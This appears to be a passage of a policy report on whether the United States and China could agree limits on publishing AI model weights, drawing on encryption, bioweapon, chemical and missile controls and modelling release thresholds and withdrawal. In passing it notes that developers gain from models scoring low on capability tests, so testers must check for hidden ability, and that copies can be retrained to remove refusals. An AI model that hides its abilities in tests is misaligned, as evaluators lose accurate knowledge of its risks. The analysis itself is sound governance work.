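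| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States agreed on limits fairly easily. | Warships and aircraft. States agreed on limits but restricted inspections or did without them. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. States agreed on limits with intrusive inspections. | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970, modern biotechnology. States agreed on almost nothing. |

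Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, including rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections.

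AI is hard to limit because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or a regiment, and because a rival allowed to examine it closely could learn about everything else that relies on it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They suggest restricting how states use such technologies instead of whether they have them, though a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

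This forecast goes beyond their evidence, because all 24 technologies are weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They left out supporting technologies such as cryptography, which AI resembles in some ways. The theory also fits some AI limits better than others. Inspectors enforcing a limit on military AI would have to work out what each model is for. Enforcing a promise not to publish weights doesn't require this, because publication breaks the promise whatever the model is for.

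Published weights pose a difficulty because copying them costs almost nothing, which the theory doesn't cover. Encryption code and research papers are also cheap to copy. Pathogens are an intermediate case, since a laboratory can grow a large quantity from one vial but has to keep it alive and contained. Making more nerve agent takes more ingredients, and making more missiles or enriched uranium takes expensive factories.

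### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If the method has no other weakness, each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, so the work for a key of k bits is

W(k) = W(40) × 2^(k − 40)

For most of the Cold War, governments were almost the only customers for encryption, and the US government licensed its export as a munition. In the 1970s, IBM and university researchers developed strong methods in public, and by the 1990s businesses wanted them for the internet. In 1992, the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of encryption with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). Each added bit doubles the time required,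 so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own standard.

Officials enforced the limit through export licenses, which worked on companies that had something to lose. They had much less power over Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer who wrote a free email program called Pretty Good Privacy with far longer keys. The program soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government didn't try to stop it.

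Foreign companies also sold strong encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about a year and a half earlier. At least 167 used methods with keys longer than 56 bits. A group that campaigned against the controls helped pay for the survey, but the products existed and customers were buying them. The German company Brokat won half of the European market for internet banking software after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

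The United States tried to get other exporting countries to match its controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 33 countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Until 1998 the group's control list covered encryption with keys of any length unless an exemption applied, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters*. That December the members removed controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits but kept them on products with longer keys. Wassenaar has no inspectors, however, and each member decides how to apply the list.

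The list also exempted software "in the public domain", and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) still does. The international limit therefore never applied to the software that was easiest to copy. Programmers who wrote free encryption software had at first feared that the 1998 decision would restrict their programs. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that they began looking for people in non-member countries to develop and distribute the programs, then read the text and concluded that it was a false alarm.

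The United States abandoned its limit soon afterwards. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers in all but a few embargoed countries. It also let anyone publish open-source encryption code after emailing the government the code's web address. In June 2002, following a change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a new rule also removed the 64-bit limit on mass-market products (Federal Register, 2002).

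Between 1992 and 1998, the key-length limit for easy export of encryption rose from 40 bits to 64. Faster computers explain only about 4 of those 24 added bits, assuming computer speed doubles every 18 months. Governments were giving way to customers who wanted strong encryption and could get it elsewhere.

Still, Diffie and Landau judge that American controls held back the spread of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. This is the strongest evidence that states can restrain something people can copy for free. The controls worked while a few identifiable manufacturers served a few customers, and failed once programmers around the world could write and share the software themselves. Open-weight AI combines features of both periods, since a few identifiable companies make the best models but anyone can share them.

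The controls also did lasting harm. Most companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one at home as well. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that attackers could trick many websites into using obsolete "export-grade" encryption that the sites still supported. Fifteen years after the export limit ended, 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

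### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, and the US government had funded both teams.

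The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them, although it had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to remove the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which approved researchers would still have received the full version. The journals held the papers back. In January about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

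The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. The Dutch government did have power over Fouchier's paper, because it treated the manuscript as an export that needed a license. It granted the license in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

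A purely advisory body had therefore delayed publication for about half a year, because the researchers wanted to publish in two particular journals and depended on public funding. A company can release model weights without a journal or public funding. The proposed compromise would also be hard to copy, since a finished model has no separate dangerous paragraphs to redact. The nearest equivalent is filtering the training data.

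Eighteen experts read Fouchier's manuscript and split closely over whether it was safe to publish, and any system of review before release could face the same problem. The US government meanwhile began to look for problems earlier. The day before the board announced its new advice, officials issued a policy for reviewing risky research that the government funds, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Reviewers who see a project before it starts can still change the research, which the board could not do because the results already existed.

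### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has 187 member states. Hospitals, universities and vaccine makers around the world already had the knowledge and equipment to grow dangerous microbes, so the negotiators banned growing them for weapons but allowed peaceful uses, such as growing anthrax to test a vaccine.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and a support office of three people handles the reports. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program that eventually employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

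Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only from defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares five international security agreements to draw lessons for AI.

In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that inspectors might learn commercial secrets and that a country could still cheat by hiding work at sites it did not have to declare. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both problems for a technology with as many uses as biotechnology.

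The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, even though chemical plants are about as common as biology laboratories. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chlorine, which cities use to clean drinking water. Nobody could monitor all the world's chlorine, so the inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, concentrate on a list of chemicals such as nerve agents and their main ingredients. The ban still applies to substances that nobody thought to list.

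Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's membership rights, while Russia blocked stronger measures against the Syrian government at the UN Security Council. When the United States determined that Russia had itself used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no formal inspection.

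### Uranium and missiles

Supplier groups are groups of exporting countries that agree on what they will sell and to whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of equipment it had received for peaceful purposes. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987. The members of each group agree on a list of items to control, write it into their own laws and refuse export licenses, but neither group has its own inspectors. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), for example, makes both groups' lists binding throughout the European Union.

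The missile regime's strictest rule covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometers was far enough to hit targets in the smallest regions where the members feared a nuclear attack. Members rarely approve such exports. They also consider whether the buyer could increase the range by reducing the weight carried, since a missile advertised at 250 kilometers with a heavy warhead might fly much farther with a light one.

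Manufacturers responded to the Missile Technology Control Regime by designing missiles to fit its export limits. Russia sells an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 kilometers and a payload of 480 kilograms. India and Russia gave their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometers, then extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016.

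The Missile Technology Control Regime had some success. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after American pressure and as foreign parts became harder to get. But North Korea never joined, and it sold missiles to Iran and helped Pakistan build its own.

Although much of the information had leaked, nuclear controls similarly slowed countries down without stopping the most determined ones. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when a similar one appeared elsewhere.

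Libya had bought centrifuge designs and thousands of parts, but it had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned the effort in 2003. Iran got further. It built facilities in secret, and international inspectors confirmed the breach of its obligations only after an opposition group exposed the facilities in 2002.

### Which lessons apply to weights?

Wasil and colleagues studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification and staff with enough expertise to keep up with the technology, and that it should offer members some benefit, as the IAEA does by helping countries with peaceful nuclear power. They warn against relying on unanimous decisions, because Russia has been able to block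 updates to Wassenaar's lists. They also point out that the nuclear and chemical inspectors can do no more about serious violations than report them to the Security Council, where politics may prevent any response.

These conclusions are sensible, but the study doesn't separate technologies that people can copy for free from those they can't. Verification achieves less when a violation is permanent. Biopreparat was exposed 16 years late, yet Russia could still close the program, whereas nobody can withdraw every copy of a published model. Sharing benefits is also a weaker incentive if a country can download a good model without joining an agreement. Members would have to offer something better than what open models already provide, such as access to stronger closed models or to chips.

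When a technology can be copied freely, bans on using it for certain purposes hold up better than other limits, because they don't depend on keeping the technology scarce. A rule against using AI to develop a biological weapon would apply to Kimi K3, to modified copies of it and to models that don't exist yet. The strongest counterexample is the Soviet Union, which signed a ban of this kind on biological weapons and broke it on a huge scale through its Biopreparat program. A government that misused a downloaded model might need only a small team, which would leave fewer people who could defect and expose the work.

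Controlling scarce physical inputs has worked even after the designs leaked, as in Libya. For AI, the obvious input is chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for controlling hardware instead of restricting weights, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, so an agreement between the two could cover most of it.

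Access to chips limits who can train a frontier model, much as access to enriched uranium limits which countries with a bomb design can build a bomb. It limits who can run a published model much less, because someone who has the weights needs only a rented server.

North Korea is the main case in which controls on physical inputs failed. It made plutonium from its own uranium in its own reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. Chips are also easier to smuggle than uranium. Gomes describes a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

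Numerical thresholds have a mixed record. The missile regime still uses its 1987 figures. The strongest evidence against thresholds is the limit on encryption key length, which rose twice and then disappeared within about a decade. Cost explains much of the difference. A missile that flies twice as far is much harder to build, but Diffie and Landau observe that very strong encryption seemed to cost no more than weak encryption, so customers saw no reason to accept less. Stronger AI models cost more to train, which should help a threshold that applies to developers. But people who download them pay nothing extra, so they would press for a higher limit, much as encryption customers did.

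Commercial pressure has weakened even the missile threshold. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as if they fell below the strictest category, which made them easier to sell.

A limit may be easier to defend if the parties agree at the start on what would justify changing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most only explain how a single country can leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would specify when developers could safely go further. If the 40-bit limit on encryption exports had come with such criteria, it might still have been lifted, but officials would have had to explain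 which danger had passed.

Norms against using a weapon can also hold when the weapon is no longer scarce. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Syria is the strongest counterexample among states, because it used chemical weapons after formally promising not to and suffered little for it.

Norms restrain private groups even less than they restrain states. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect needed a chemical plant, trained chemists and a lot of money to make it. Governments can discourage one another through reputation and the threat of retaliation, but neither has much effect on a small group that expects to stay anonymous. A downloaded model also leaves fewer traces than a chemical plant.

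## What would a shared US–China threshold for releasing weights look like?

Encryption and missile controls used numerical thresholds, such as 40 bits or 300 kilometers. The United States and China have not agreed on a number for releasing weights, or on a test that could produce one. The closest they have come is a sentence about open-source AI in a statement that ministers from all 21 APEC economies issued in July 2026. A threshold could limit computation or tested capability, delay releases, or require them to happen in stages. How long it lasted would depend partly on what other countries released and how easily either side could withdraw.

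### What did ministers agree in Chengdu?

China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired a meeting of APEC's ministers for telecommunications and digital policy in Chengdu on July 23, 2026. In paragraph 15 of their official statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers encourage members to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance" at every stage from development to deployment, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. The same sentence appears in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), from a forum held there the next day.

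The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported that the 21 economies had signed the ministers' statement, while APEC refers only to "consensus outcomes". The difference matters little because APEC cooperation is voluntary and non-binding. The leaders repeated that principle in November in their Shenzhen Outlook, according to the Chinese text in TMTPost's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026). Neither the Outlook nor the leaders' separate statement on technology and jobs, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), mentions open source. The commitment therefore comes from ministers, not from Xi and Trump.

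The ministers encouraged support for secure open models but didn't ask anyone to hold back insecure ones. They also didn't say what counts as strong security assurance, who should test for it, or what a developer should do with a model that lacks it. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days later, nobody could tell from the statement whether the release met the standard.

The wording also differs between languages. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) gives the forum's version in both Chinese and English. In English, "security assurance" usually means evidence that a system is secure. The Chinese phrase means protective measures, and its word for security, *anquan*, can also mean safety. A developer that added a filter but never tested it might meet the Chinese wording but not the English.

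Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told The News International that the phrase gives hesitant governments a way to test and adopt open models. That seems a fair assessment. The US and China have both accepted that their support for open models should depend on security, and negotiators could now try to define "security".

### Who has proposed a joint standard?

Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, propose starting with a US–China working group of technical and policy experts, which would not require a treaty. The group would consult each country's leading developers, meet regularly and compare concerns. If that went well, it would write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later discuss red lines for both open and closed models. They see some common ground already. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws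 more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. They also warn that each side will be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies. Their plan leaves the group to set the threshold, which is sensible for a first step but postpones the hardest argument.

In a July article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorized auditors certify models that meet them. Washington could enforce the standards on foreign open models by requiring Hugging Face, GitHub and cloud companies to check that a model is certified before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. MacCarthy thinks both countries have a reason to cooperate, because without security guarantees each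 will end up banning the other's models. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models.

MacCarthy's proposal starts with a neutral body but ends with "US safety certifications", and Beijing would surely object to letting Washington certify Chinese models. Modified copies are another weakness, because a certificate for the original model gives little assurance about a version retrained to remove its refusals, and a site that hosts huge numbers of modified models can't send each one to an auditor.

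In a Caixin essay, Abiri asks the two governments to discuss developers' duties before release, but says that an idea now embedded in American policy is an obstacle. Washington's secret testing framework is one obstacle, since it covers only closed models.

Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. The London scientists' call for tests above a set level of hacking ability is probably the closest that Track II talks, in which experts meet without official authority, have come to a threshold. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that the two governments first agree on what counts as a "major" risk could also lead to one. Several treaty proposals that Finke cites would limit the development of frontier AI. Such a limit also restricts what anyone can publish, but it requires inspections, which a release threshold does not.

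### Four ways to draw the line

| Design | Measurement problem | How it ages | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation limit | Outsiders have to estimate how much training a model received | Allows more capable models every year | Efficient developers, and those that distill |
| Tested capability limit | Developers gain from low scores, and small tests are noisy | Holds steady, but people get more out of published models | Closed developers, and whoever writes the tests |
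| Fixed delay behind the frontier | Someone has to decide when the frontier reached a given level | Moves with the frontier, so it never expires | Closed developers, mostly American |
| Staged release | Someone has to decide when each stage is complete | Works less well as attackers find substitutes faster | Early recipients, and developers with enough chips to sell access |

A computation limit would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a set number of operations. It is the easiest rule to plan for, because developers know before training whether they will be allowed to publish. Governments already use such thresholds for other purposes. The European Union's testing requirement uses 10²⁵ operations, and Beijing's draft export catalogue uses a figure ten times higher, 10²⁶.

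Finke points out that such a cap doesn't stop progress, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a limit that starts at N₀ and is meant to block the same capability after t years has to shrink to

N(t) = N₀ / rᵗ

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, the low end of the estimates, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. That is a fifth of what Epoch estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Few developers would accept a limit that fell so fast, but a fixed limit would soon keep very little capability from being released. In the meantime, a fixed limit would favor Chinese companies that have learned to manage with few chips.

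A limit on the capabilities a model shows in tests would address the danger directly. It would have to apply to the model after hostile fine-tuning, for the reasons OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. A developer that wanted to release its weights would want the model to score low, so testers would have to check for hidden ability.

Chance also affects the result. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one run out of ten. If the rule set that as the limit, a model whose true success rate was 20 percent, twice the limit, would still pass 38 percent of the time. With 100 runs and a maximum of ten successes, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The larger test would be affordable, costing about $4,600 at GLM-5.2's prices.

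A harder problem is that capability isn't the only thing that matters. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule. Two equally capable models might deserve different treatment if attackers can already get a substitute for one, or if defenders could start using one much sooner than the other.

A fixed delay would let a developer release a model's weights only after closed models of the same ability had been available for, say, a year. The best open models already trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on most measures, so a delay shorter than that would change little. At the recent rate of progress, a year's delay would keep open models about 14 points behind closed ones on Epoch's index, compared with an average of 8 points in early 2026.

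The dispute would be over when the waiting period begins. If it began when a closed model went on sale, a laboratory could delay its rivals by withholding its best model. If it began when the laboratory finished training, someone would have to inspect the laboratory. A Chinese company that took the lead in some field, as Moonshot briefly did in front-end coding, would have no closed model to wait for, so the period would have to begin with its own launch. Beijing might also dislike the rule itself, because it would give closed developers, most of them American, a permanent head start.

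Under staged release, a developer would give a model first to selected defenders, then to paying customers through its own service, and only later publish the weights. Developers have done versions of this voluntarily. Commey notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, however, published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them.

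Each stage should end when it has achieved specific results, rather than on a set date. For Commey, these would include tested patches and help for organizations that couldn't install them alone. The two governments would then have to agree on who counts as a defender. American hospitals would want early access to Chinese models, and Chinese telecom companies would want early access to American ones, but every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

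The most workable arrangement would probably combine several designs. The two countries could use training compute to decide which models need testing, since it is known before training ends. A fixed capability limit suits biological risks, where the harm could last for decades, while a delayed release suits hacking risks, because defenders can use the extra time to fix software. A single numerical threshold would be simpler, but it would be too strict for some risks and too lax for others.

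### When is mutual restraint stable?

Suppose each government decides whether its developers may publish models above the threshold. Each cell in the table below gives Washington's payoff, then Beijing's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Beijing withholds | Beijing releases |
|---|---|---|
| Washington withholds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Washington releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both withhold, neither gains by changing its mind, because a lone releaser gets 3 instead of 4. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. But mutual release is stable too, since a government that withholds alone gets 1 instead of 2. What each does depends on what it expects of the other. If p is the probability that the other side withholds, and v is the value of mutual restraint, withholding is at least as good as releasing when

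pv + (1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(v − 2). With v at 4, each government has to think it at least as likely as not that the other will comply.

Suppose Mistral or a Korean developer publishes models above the threshold, and this cuts the value of mutual restraint to 2.5 while leaving the other payoffs unchanged. Each government then prefers to release whatever the other does, because releasing yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the other withholds, and 2 rather than 1 if the other releases. They end up with 2 each, when they would have had 2.5 each if both had withheld. Even a smaller drop makes restraint harder to sustain. If mutual restraint is worth 3.5, each side needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will withhold, and if it is worth 3, each side needs to be certain.

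The other payoffs probably don't stay the same. If Mistral already gives away a comparable model, an American or Chinese company that releases its own weights despite the agreement will win fewer customers. If the payoff for releasing alone fell to 2.2, restraint, at 2.5, would be stable again. Outside releases damage an agreement most when they make the public less safe but still leave a large market for whoever defects.

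Governments would also face the choice again with each new generation of models. If one release ended all future restraint, the defector would get 3 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 2.5 each time. A government would keep withholding weights if it valued the next round at least half as much as the current one, but a president near the end of a term might value it less than that.

### Whom does withholding delay?

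The game gives safety a single value for each country. Commey divides that value among skilled attackers, opportunists and defenders. In Commey's model, a developer has a system useful for both attack and defense, and a planner chooses one of four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with minimal safeguards.

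If the developer withholds the weights, skilled attackers look for a substitute. They may steal weights, distill a hosted model or download a foreign one. Defenders look for substitutes too. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds them. Publication gives the model to everyone at once, so it adds

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group.

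In Commey's illustrative example, skilled attackers would get such a model by other means at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), then after one year publication adds 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Defenders would therefore lose more than skilled attackers if the model were withheld. Opportunists, however, have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication adds nearly 1 to their expected capability.

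With every input at Commey's starting value, the best policy is early access for defenders, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then open weights with few safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and open weights with few safeguards in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came first in 32 percent of combinations when Commey widened the ranges and in 8 percent when Commey narrowed them. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the model can't settle whether to publish a particular system, but it helps show which facts the decision depends on.

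The model has one developer and no treaty, but attackers can find substitutes in foreign releases, and a US–China threshold would prevent some of those releases. In the model, controlled access wins about twice as often when attackers find substitutes slowly compared with defenders as when they find them quickly. This gives some support to the game's assumption that withholding together is worth much more than withholding alone. But a threshold would also take foreign models away from defenders. If it slowed both groups equally, attackers would keep their relative advantage. An agreement would therefore work better if it gave defenders in both countries access to the withheld models.

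A head start for defenders helps only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, which gives these results:

| Head start | Chance that protection comes first |
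|---|---|
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3's weights | 7% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 264 days, as with GPT-2 | 66% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No time limit | 72% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first several months. After that, faster patching would help more than a longer wait. The figure for 11 days overstates the benefit of Moonshot's wait, because Moonshot opened hosted access to customers generally instead of giving defenders a private head start.

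### What happens when a party leaves?

A country that withdraws from a release agreement may have years of finished models that it can publish the same day, whereas one that withdraws from a limit on training must still train a model before it gains anything. Rejoining the release agreement later would not make the published weights private again.

The backlog of unreleased capability depends on the threshold's design. Suppose the threshold is a fixed capability limit set at today's frontier, and closed models keep improving by 14 points a year. After three years, a country with frontier models could leave the agreement and immediately release weights 42 points above the limit. If the agreement instead delayed each release by one year, that country would never have more than about 14 points of unreleased capability. A delay holds back less capability than a fixed limit, but its collapse would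 be much less dangerous.

Many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. Some, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also require it to explain what extraordinary events made it leave. Finke notes that such clauses can cause disputes, and that the United Nations doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

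Finke recommends that an agreement capping training computation require four months' notice for withdrawal, because a country outside the agreement might start building a large data center and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest such project so far took about four months. This notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

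A release agreement needs notice for a different reason, which is to give the other side's defenders time to prepare. The departing country could release weights immediately, so the notice period should depend on how long those defenders need. On Commey's illustrative numbers, four months would give them about an even chance of being ready, and only if they could use the withheld models in the meantime. If members can't physically stop one another, as Finke assumes, a country's main reason to wait the four months would be its reputation.

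Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't reliably keep either country in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause can't withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties didn't foresee, that removes an essential basis for their consent, and that radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. For a release agreement, the equivalent would be Mistral publishing a model far above the threshold. Since everyone can already foresee that, neither government could easily cite it as legal grounds for withdrawing, though it might well leave anyway.

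Negotiators could instead write a matching clause. If an outsider published a model above the threshold, members could publish models up to the same level. The naval treaty of 1936 had a similar provision, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States used it to raise their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan had stayed out and wouldn't disclose its plans. A matching clause would let Moonshot and Meta compete with Mistral without releasing everything they had withheld. But it would also let an outsider set the threshold, and the two governments would have to agree on how capable the outside model was.

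A fixed expiry date carries a similar risk to withdrawal. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing, and that the date gives opponents of renewal something to organize around. Under a release agreement, developers would need to do little more to prepare than upload files. The parties could reduce the risk by giving each withheld model its own release date, set when its developer finishes it, and by requiring a country that leaves the agreement to keep to those dates. No court could enforce this, but the other country would at least know which models to prepare for and when.

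## What can the two governments agree on after capabilities have spread?

Washington and Beijing can still agree on how they will use AI, because a promise about a government's own conduct doesn't depend on who else has the technology. If Xi Jinping promises that only a person will decide to launch a Chinese nuclear weapon, China can keep that promise no matter how many people download Kimi K3. If Mistral published a stronger model, a release threshold would lose value, but this promise would not.

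But a use commitment binds only the states that make it, not Russia, North Korea, or a criminal with a rented server. The two governments can only help each other defend against these actors.

### What have they promised?

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments had reached. It was not a formal agreement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

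The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, summarize it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is broader than what the presidents agreed to. A government could honor the statement while software analyzes satellite data, reports an incoming attack and recommends a response that the president has a few minutes to accept. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two sides to look for narrower red lines both could accept.

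The military understanding from Shenzhen is known only from Scott Bessent's description. According to AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Warships of both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The first version would forbid this, but the second presumably would not. Bessent didn't explain what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, can cancel it, or merely set the rules a year earlier.

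The two governments published matching texts in 2026 on only one of the three commitments, the incident channel. Neither text, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, defines an incident.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi affirmed this jointly with Biden | How far software may shape the advice |
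| Military actions, November 2026 | Humans are involved, and AI doesn't launch major actions alone | Nothing in the readout of the meeting | "Involved" and "major" |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, what happens after an alert |

### Could anyone check that a human decided?

An outside observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer or a program ordered it. The same launcher can take orders from either, and technicians can switch between them with a software update that satellites cannot detect. To find out which was in use, inspectors would have to read the software and procedures for a rival's weapons, which armed forces guard more closely than almost anything else. A demonstration would show only the version of the software that the host had loaded that day.

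Open weights make this slightly worse because a military can run a downloaded model on its own servers. With a closed model, the outside supplier's staff may notice how the military uses it and object.

A person who takes part may still not be deciding much. Suppose a program recommends 60 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, with a minute for each. The records show 60 human decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether the officer ever rejected a target or had enough information to do so.

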